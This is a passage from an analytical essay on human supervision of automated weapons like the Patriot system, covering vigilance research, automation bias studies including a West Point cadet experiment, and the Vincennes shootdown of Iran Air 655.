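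The plan to attack at night assumes that farmers will not be working then, but in some places they harvest through the night. A careful commander would check for this beforehand, and would want someone to examine what the weapon hit before sending out the next one. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, that the weapon does not learn during use and that its users know its limits. The last assumption is hard to meet, because people learn much of what they know about a weapon's limits by checking it in use. So under his conditions a force doesn't need a live supervisor for each attack, but it relies more on the checks before and after.

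Santoro reaches a similar position with a different argument. His Modern War Institute essay gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They have to judge the van by cues such as how it moves and whether it is near known threats. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress, which is no basis for a life-and-death decision. Even if every situation in war is new, one that defeats a well-trained model will probably defeat a hurried person too.

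A force cannot eliminate both missed real threats and attacks on innocent vans, so it has to choose how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Santoro thinks people accountable for doctrine and law should make that choice in advance, rather than leave individual operators to improvise it under fire.

Santoro is surely right about the balance. His argument against the soldier is weaker, because it leaves out information that never reaches the model. A soldier may have just heard on the radio that a white ambulance is on its way. Santoro limits his claim to operators who know no more than the system does, but operators often know more. Patriot crews, for instance, also use intelligence reports that the radar cannot supply.

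He also keeps people in live operations. He wants operators to monitor the system as a whole, ask whether its pattern of engagements is drifting, and step in when something is going wrong systemically. This still requires vigilance, as well as enough engagements to form a pattern. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in Iraq in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. A system that wrongly engaged a friend one time in ten would have about a 35 percent chance of making no such mistake in its first ten engagements. Monitoring for drift suits software that makes hundreds of recommendations a day much better than a missile battery that fires a few times in a war.

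### The supervisor as cover

A more cynical objection is that "human oversight" often involves no real checking. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They use "humanwashing" to mean language that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its uncomfortable downsides.

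They see a legal incentive to add a person to an automated process. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a person may escape the corresponding obligations, whatever that person does. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

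Wilson and colleagues write about decision software in general and do not measure how common the practice is. They also accept that some systems have a genuine loop, such as a remotely operated robot, where a person receives sensor information and sends instructions back. Patriot comes fairly close to that description. Their criticism fits targeting software better, because staff may approve a recommendation and never learn the result. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is of it.

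The criticism also applies in part to Patriot. Hawley writes that air and missile defence systems must operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody has clearly defined. Officials and developers confidently claim to meet it even when it means little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

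When such a system fails, the operator may also take the blame, despite having had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names such operators after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, however, the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Someone had left valves on the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded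 there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but she objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored trouble with the plant's filters.

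The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 resembles this in part. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. He says the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. The officer did have some control, since his order set off the launch and the crews could have destroyed the missile in flight. The Army's inquiry also criticised the training. But reprimanding one officer understates how much the people who gave Patriot an all-or-nothing automatic mode influenced the outcome.

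Filler describes the same problem among senior leaders. He warns that AI can serve them as a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation procedures make an attack feel technically authorised, so no leader feels responsible for it. Leaders can then claim that they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent an error, leaving their subordinates to take the blame.

These criticisms apply to pretended verification, so they do not undermine the case for real verification. However, they do show that an institution can use the conclusion that "users must keep verifying" to blame users. A fair version of that requirement would assign a check only to someone with the information, time and authority to carry it out, and would hold the institution responsible when it failed to provide them.

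### Where the checking goes

Most of the objections move the checking to another time or another person. In Wood's version, the commander does it when choosing the place and the targets. In Santoro's, designers do most of it in advance and operators watch for patterns. Both versions depend on accurate knowledge of how the machine behaves, and that knowledge goes out of date unless someone keeps comparing the machine's results with what people wanted. Hawley's objection instead reduces how much anyone should expect of the operator, and therefore increases what designers, trainers and commanders must do.

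The fifth premise holds only if it is reworded. For each important kind of departure, someone must be able to detect and correct it at some point before the harm becomes unacceptable. If nobody can, the force must restrict the machine to places where that departure would do little damage, or not use it. Wiener's warning applies to these cases because nobody will be able to correct the purpose later.

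A fault that first appears in combat, seconds before the machine fires, is difficult to handle under any arrangement. The designers did not foresee it, the commander had no reason to restrict the machine's use, and no pattern has emerged yet. Only the crew can stop the launch, and they will often fail. If a machine initiated eight wrongful launches in a campaign and its crews stopped a quarter of them, they would save two aircraft and lose six. Saving two is reason enough to keep the crew's veto. But a designer who had counted on the crews to stop every wrongful launch would have seen no need for other safeguards against them.

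## Why operators lose vigilance and struggle to take back control

In 2004, a year after Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, Major General Michael Vane wrote to the Army's researchers to ask, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley received the message and understood at once that it was about the two aircraft.

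Vane was describing two separate difficulties: staying alert through long quiet hours, and taking over in one busy minute from a machine that has been handling the situation. Measures that help with one can make the other worse.

### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. Research on vigilance began during the Second World War, when British airmen using radar to search for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

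In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, British military personnel watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. They had to report each time it jumped a double step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once per hundred movements. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

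*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews, reports that detection accuracy in Mackworth's clock-watching task fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth gave one group a second display with an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour and told them to expect more signals then, but they did no better. A telephone message urging participants to try harder sharply improved their performance, but listening for the call while watching the clock had made them perform worse overall.

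Many later experiments have reproduced this fall, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows results from three laboratories where participants detected between 67 and 85 percent of the signals at the start and between about 50 and 75 percent by the end.

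But the decrement does not always appear. In experiments by Adams and his associates, participants watched between 6 and 36 places where a signal might appear, and their detection rate barely fell over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. Individuals also rarely follow the smooth curve of group averages. The psychologist Hancock argues that the decrement is a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a tedious watch on people who have no stake in it. A study of people reading mammograms gives him some support, since their ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines do occur in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

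I would not, then, take Mackworth's half hour as the limit for any particular crew. His signals, at thirty-six double steps an hour, also came far more often than any Vane had in mind, and that rate would make a busy watch for an air-defence battery.

### Seeing a signal and reporting it

An observer who reports nothing may have seen nothing, or may have seen something and decided it was not worth reporting. In the early 1960s, psychologists began using signal detection theory to tell these possibilities apart. In this theory, every event gives the observer some evidence, weak or strong, that a signal is present. Signals give stronger evidence on average than other events, but the ranges overlap, so the observer has to set a threshold and report whatever exceeds it.

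Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Call the share of signals that the observer reports H, and the share of other events that the observer reports by mistake F. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold lies midway between the averages. The observer then reports 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of other events. If the threshold rises by one standard deviation, those figures fall to 50 percent and 2 percent. The observer can tell signals from other events as well as before but misses about three times as many signals.

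Observers have reason to raise their threshold for reporting a signal when signals are rare. If half of all events are signals, an observer who wants to make the fewest total misses and false alarms should put the threshold at the midpoint. If only one event in ten is a signal, the best threshold is higher, and the same observer reports 46 percent of signals. At one in a hundred, the observer reports about 10 percent, even without any fatigue. A lower threshold is justified if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but at one in a hundred it would have to be 99 times worse to bring the threshold back to the midpoint. That ratio is hard to justify for an air-defence crew, because both mistakes can kill.

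Experimental results are broadly consistent with the theory. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets between 2 and 36 percent, and participants detected more targets but also raised more false alarms when targets were common. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that people begin a watch expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn the real rate, which would explain part of the vigilance decrement.

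Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity also falls. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in many modern experiments make almost no false alarms to begin with. If they become more cautious, only their correct detections can fall much, so their calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included words for other creatures as lures. Comparing responses to the targets and the lures showed that people had become more cautious over time but their sensitivity had not fallen.

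Other researchers point to lapses, moments when the watcher is not paying attention at all. A 2021 analysis found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same method confirmed only the increases in caution and lapses. *The vigilance decrement* nevertheless rejects the view that sensitivity never declines.

This disagreement about measurement affects what a commander should do. A rest break can help an operator whose attention is lapsing, but it won't help a well-rested one who has correctly learned that the machine is almost never wrong.

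### Exhausted or underused

One of the two main explanations of why attention fails on a long watch is that looking for something hard to see on a sparse display uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Attention often declines more when the task is harder, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Watching is also more stressful than it looks. Stress hormones rise during a watch, and in one experiment participants' ratings of their own fatigue went up by 120 percent in 40 minutes.

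The other explanation is underload. A monotonous task bores people, their minds wander, and they carry on mechanically. Researchers have found that people perform worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. Participants also report more unrelated thoughts as a session continues, and they do better when the task is more varied or engaging.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), an experiment closer to military work, Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise several simulated drones for four hours. Software did most of the planning, and participants had to give it input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They were distracted almost half the time. But the second-best performer, who scored only 1 percent below the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session. He returned his attention to the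 vehicles often enough to give the software input when required. Operators can evidently look away without doing much worse when work arrives slowly and can wait a little, but a missile crew cannot count on either condition.

Several theories try to combine the two explanations. One is that people perform best when demand is moderate and worse when it is higher or lower. A recent experiment found this pattern, but others have not always done so. Another theory is that the mental resource stays constant, but people gradually lose control over it and more of it goes to their own thoughts. A third is that people's thoughts drift because they unconsciously weigh a dull task against more rewarding things they could be doing.

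The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could apply to the same crew on the same night, depending on whether the screen is empty or crowded. Giving operators extra jobs to relieve boredom is therefore risky. A job that keeps them alert during a quiet shift may compete for their attention when an attack begins, much as waiting for a telephone call harmed the performance of Mackworth's participants.

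Lack of sleep makes operators less vigilant. In a simulated radar task, participants detected 100 percent of targets after 6 hours awake but 70 percent after 66 hours.

### A hundred false alarms for one error

When a machine is nearly always right, even an alert operator may be wrong most of the times they challenge it. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine mislabels one track in 10,000, and that the operator challenges 90 percent of the wrong labels and only 1 percent of the right ones. Over 10,000 tracks, the operator will on average make 0.9 challenges to the single wrong label and about 100 to the 9,999 right ones, so only about one challenge in 101 is justified.

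This operator is very good, with a d′ of about 3.6. But if the battery handles 100 tracks a day, the operator still challenges the machine wrongly about once a day and rightly only about once every 111 days. Each mistaken challenge takes time and attention, and during a real attack it could let a missile through. A reasonable person would start to demand stronger evidence before challenging the machine.

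The table shows the effect of doing so. The operator's sensitivity is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes.

| Right labels challenged | Wrong labels challenged | Challenges per 10,000 tracks | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 11 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 1.5 | 31% |

A commander who saw only the challenges would probably prefer the operator in the last row, who seldom interrupts and is right nearly a third of the time when he or she does. But that operator also lets through more than half of the machine's errors, and the unit's records won't show this until one of those errors destroys something.

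The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, which makes a brittle machine look better than it is. A crew might encounter no errors for a year and then several in an afternoon, when it has become used to not challenging the machine. Over-reliance on a machine's advice has other causes, but crews can develop it this way without any exaggerated faith in computers.

### One minute to take over

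An operator who notices that something is wrong must then find out what is happening and respond, possibly by hand. This depends on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes the link between situation awareness and vigilance among network-security analysts, who investigate long lists of alerts, most of them false. How well they understand the threats depends on how long they can keep paying attention.

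Attention alone may not be enough, however. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave participants a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommended or made decisions. They varied how much control participants kept, and at some point the program failed. People who had worked under fuller automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. Those who had kept some part in the decisions did better. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, because people understand something better when they work it out themselves than when they watch a machine do it.

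This could help explain why a Patriot officer can have every track on the screen and still be unprepared. The computer has been classifying and ranking the tracks all day, so when the officer doubts a label, the reasons for it are not already in mind, and collecting them takes part of the minute. The experiment tested navigation, so it should not be used to estimate the delay in seconds for a missile battery.

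Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, explains why automation can leave operators unprepared to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hard parts. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who spends years monitoring may be a novice again by the time the machine fails. That failure is likely to happen in abnormal conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

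A sudden increase in work may also impair vigilance by itself. *Vigilance and Target Detection* raises this possibility for tank crews, who under the Army doctrine of the time could wait up to 72 hours at the edge of a battle with little to do. In a 1975 experiment by Krulewitz and colleagues, people who moved abruptly from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected fewer signals than people who had faced the fast stream all along. But in a 1990 study, people who switched from one monitoring task to two did as well as those who had handled both from the start, while performance suffered among those who switched from two tasks to one. A drop in workload can therefore impair vigilance too, and a crew that has just fought off an attack may be less able to watch for the next.

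### Shorter watches

A break fully restored the vigilance of Mackworth's participants, so the obvious remedy is to shorten the watch. In a 1958 laboratory study, even a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in vigilance.

In 1989, Johnson and McMenemy had Army soldiers stand in a foxhole position for three hours of simulated sentry duty. When silhouettes of enemy troops popped up, the soldiers pressed a key and fired a rifle simulator. They became slower to detect the targets as time passed, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less, though they did not test shorter shifts, since every soldier served the full three hours. Patriot crews typically serve 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, far longer than the recommended limit.

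Rotation requires more operators. If the two soldiers at a Patriot battery's screens each watched for one hour and then had two hours off, the battery would need six qualified operators for every shift and a handover every hour. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An incoming Patriot operator would need something similar, or the unit would lose the tired operator's knowledge of the air picture at each change. Staggering the changes so that the two operators never leave together would reduce this risk.

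Adding a second person to the same watch does not reliably improve detection. Some experiments found that teams detected more than individuals, others found no difference, and in at least one the teams did worse. In a 1969 study, a companion improved a watcher's performance only if the companion could see how well the watcher was doing.

### Planted errors

Airport security software projects images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was not real. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback on their performance.

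Laboratory studies suggest that training and feedback could somewhat improve operators' vigilance. People who trained with frequent signals did better in later sessions than people who trained with rare ones, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. Feedback on results also improves detection, and Mackworth found early on that it could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement.

In the earlier illustration, suppose the unit plants one wrong label in every hundred tracks. Over 10,000 tracks, the operator would make about 191 challenges, of which 91 would be justified, 90 of them by planted errors. The operator would no longer feel that challenging the machine nearly always ends in embarrassment.

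The method poses dangers on a live weapon that it does not pose at an airport. The missile that destroyed the F/A-18 pursued a false track, so engineers would have to make it impossible for a launcher to act on a planted one. Operators might also come to assume that any odd track is a test, and lose seconds deciding whether to believe it. Trainers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so a crew could become excellent at catching those and still miss an unfamiliar one.

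### Handing the task back

Another remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. In the first 40 minutes of automation, every group detected few of the failures. Some participants then took over the engine task for 10 minutes, while a comparison group left it automated. After the automation resumed, the participants who had taken over detected significantly more of its failures than before.

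The method takes only ten minutes and deals with both of Vane's difficulties, because it keeps people practised as well as attentive. It also avoids the problem with planted errors, since nobody has to guess how the machine will fail. But a simulated engine display is much simpler than an air battle, and the unit would have to choose the moment carefully, because a handover in the middle of an attack would create the re-entry problem it was supposed to prevent.

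Patriot crews already engage aircraft manually under the Army's current rules, so they have a natural occasion for this kind of practice. They have no such occasion with ballistic missiles, because crews could never do that task by hand and so cannot take it back for ten minutes. They can still practise the judgement that comes before the launch, by working out what a track is before they look at the computer's label.

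## Trusting the machine too much or too little

An operator who identifies a track before looking at the computer's label will sometimes disagree with the label, and must then decide which answer to act on. Even a rested, attentive operator can accept a wrong label or overrule a correct one.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from a Georgetown University research centre, describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer fires at a friendly aircraft because the computer has misidentified it as a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The paper's example of omission is the first fatal American crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. The driver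 was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

Complacency means checking a machine less than its record justifies. It differs from the vigilance decrement because a complacent operator may be fresh and working hard on something else. People also sometimes defer wrongly without being complacent, when they look at the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement, although nobody there had to decide in seconds or watch an empty screen. According to Kahn and colleagues, people accepted the system's errors despite substantial contrary evidence, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

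The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation at hand justifies.

Whether an officer should defer to a computer depends on how accurate each is in the current setting. Suppose a track can only be a friend or an enemy, the officer is right 80 percent of the time, the computer is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 tracks they will disagree about 23 times. The computer will be right in 19 of those cases and the officer in 4, so the officer should usually defer. Now suppose the computer's accuracy drops to 60 percent in crowded airspace. They will disagree about 44 times, and the officer will be right in 32 of those cases. An officer who always deferred to the computer,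 or always overruled it, would do badly in one of these settings. And because killing a friend and letting a missile through are not equally bad, even being right in 19 of 23 disagreements may not be enough to justify firing.

### The steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the founding experiment on complacency in 1993. Much as in their 1996 study of handing work back to the operator, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the faults throughout four half-hour sessions, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

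People with the changing routine detected 82 percent of the faults that the routine missed, while people with a steady routine detected only 33 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, the gauges were the participants' only task, and they detected the routine's failures very efficiently whether it was steady or not. Their eyesight and alertness were evidently good enough, so the earlier result does not appear to be another vigilance decrement. Participants who also had to manage steering and fuel had stopped looking at the gauges.

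Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that when an automated aid missed an event or gave wrong advice, people who had the aid did worse than they would have without it. Everyone flew a simulation with gauges that were always correct, and some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that announced events and recommended responses. When the computer failed to announce an event, the people who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people with only the gauges. When it recommended something wrong, the people who had it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they had learned in training that the gauges were right.

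Students in a simulation have less training than a crew and much less to lose, so these percentages don't apply to a missile battery. But the experiments show that both errors occur in people who are neither tired nor bored.

A more accurate machine can lead to more undetected errors if people check it less carefully. The number of undetected errors is the number the machine makes multiplied by the share that people miss. If a machine errs 10 times in 100 and its operator catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 get through. If engineers reduce its errors to 4 in 100, but the operator relaxes and catches only 25 percent, 3 get through. In the 1993 experiment, people missed 18 percent of the failures with the changing routine and 67 percent with the steady one. An upgrade that weakened checking by that much would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the machine's errors to keep the number of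 undetected errors from rising.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found the same pattern across a number of studies. People made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes a little too far, because the comparison mixes how accurate the aid was with how consistent it was. The 33 percent in the 1993 experiment likewise combines people who had the good routine with people who had the poor one. The evidence best supports the conclusion that people stop checking a machine that performs consistently.

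Accuracy probably matters as well, because checking a more accurate machine reveals errors less often. A busy operator who checks it less may be using the time sensibly. This makes complacency hard to prove in any one case, since even someone who checks at the right interval will miss a few failures. An investigator would have to show that the operator checked too rarely, not just that the operator missed a failure.

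### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Most of this research comes from cockpits, hospitals and psychology laboratories. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a military decision in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and, in cities only, China and Russia.

The participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had ten or seven seconds for each, and some of the features were hidden.

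Each time, the participant first gave an answer. In eight-ninths of the experimental conditions, the participant then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change that answer. The text described the source either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still undergoing testing. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. In the remaining ninth, the participant received no advice.

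Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If the pattern is real, a short introductory course could leave an operator more inclined to defer to the machine than no course at all.

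In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a small bonus towards their grade. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Cadets deferred to the AI less than the public did. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Either result was plausible beforehand. Officers under pressure to act fast might hand too much over to a machine that is supposed to be accurate, but cadets study military technology whatever their subject and can expect lives to depend on it.

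The cadets also paid more attention than the matched members of the public to how well the source of the advice had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the text called the source extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still undergoing testing. The public changed theirs about equally often, in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of cases. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

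Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is at least a sensible reflex. But the experimenters had the "extensively tested" source give as many wrong answers as the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, and the experiment could not show whether they would notice if that claim were false.

### What the percentages count

The study's simple counts give low figures for automation bias, but its statistical regression gives rates about twice as high. The first three rows below come from the counts and the last from the regression.

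| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The difference comes from the denominator. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 trials for 236 cadets. That is close to the 516 in the table, so the table apparently counts every easier trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. But participants could follow wrong advice only in trials where the advice was wrong. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 such trials, or 8 percent, and the public did so in 143 of about 796, or 18 percent.

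The regression uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its estimates are almost the same, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. These are the figures to use for what happens when the machine is wrong. Nearly one young civilian in five gave up, within seconds, an answer they could have checked. The session was far too short for vigilance to fade.

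The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret, because they seem to include people who kept their answer when the machine had just confirmed it. By these figures, cadets rejected right advice as often as the public did, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from following bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. But if about half the advice was right, cadets rejected right advice 229 times out of some 258, or 89 percent of the time. That is scarcely possible, because in practice they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, and so would usually have agreed with right advice before they saw it.

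The study acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. The near-identical figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent are therefore very weak evidence that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians. A better measure would count only the trials in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

### Why the cadets did better

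Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with 14 percent answering both of the survey's quiz questions on it correctly, compared with 0.3 percent of the original 9,000. They were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but more likely to call it dangerous and less likely to think it more accurate than people.

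The regression gives this explanation little support, however. With cadet status controlled for, neither knowledge of AI nor opinions about it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Some other feature of West Point may be responsible, such as the kind of student it admits or its training in making decisions. The two groups also answered at different times, the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets attend one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public averaged 52 percent in the practice rounds, little better than guessing between two answers, so many of them may have had no firm view to defend. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is only a rough measure of skill.

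Little of this applies directly to a serving crew. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. It tested only errors of commission, because participants never had a chance to notice something the machine failed to mention. They also got no feedback after practice, so they could not develop the complacency that comes from long, good experience with a machine. Participants gave their own answer first, whereas a Patriot officer normally sees the track with the computer's label already on it, which probably makes deferring easier. The study recommends repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

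Researchers studying serving personnel have mostly asked what they think of AI. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment conducted in the US military, which showed participants hypothetical systems with randomly varied features and used their answers to infer which features matter. Kahn and colleagues read it, together with an earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. That is somewhat reassuring, but at West Point, opinions about AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice, so a cautious answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence of what the same officer would do at a console.

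### The Vincennes

The case that writers most readily cite to show the danger of trusting a machine too little is the USS Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and flew towards the ship. The missile hit about seven minutes after the first radar contact. The captain had decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

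Kahn and colleagues write in their Georgetown paper that the ship's Aegis system identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The West Point study makes the stronger claim that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected a correct identification and substituted their own wrong judgement, which makes this a case of algorithm aversion.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that Aegis recorded a steady climb and a single identification code, of a type that airliners use but any aircraft can send. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner or anything else, so the crew had no machine identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of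 aircraft from another, and that people still had to judge the type themselves. One operator first entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy". Another later labeled its symbol on the large screen "F-14", a fighter that Iran flew.

The mistaken label probably began with too much trust in another piece of equipment. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the ship's identification supervisor selected it on his console and sent out the coded radio query. The equipment accepted replies only from within a range gate, which stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The supervisor saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. He attributed the reply to the airliner when it almost certainly came from something else,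 an error closer to automation bias than to aversion.

From then on, people mostly trusted each other. The sailor who passed on tactical information became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and called out that it was descending and speeding up, although the readout at his own station would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this to the captain without checking his own readout. He later said he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was watching the gunboats, and he usually left the readouts to operators with more training in them. One officer did jump up and suggest that it was a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

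The Navy doctors who advised the investigation thought the tactical information sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario he already believed. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, as its altitude.

*Machine Failing* gives more weight to later studies that blamed information overload and unwieldy displays rather than a shared delusion. Ding traces the displays to the way the Navy bought the system. RCA, which developed Aegis, drew up the software requirements and sent them to the Navy for review. According to one of its engineers, a single meeting of a few hours followed, which left little chance to learn what sailors would need in a fight. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA.

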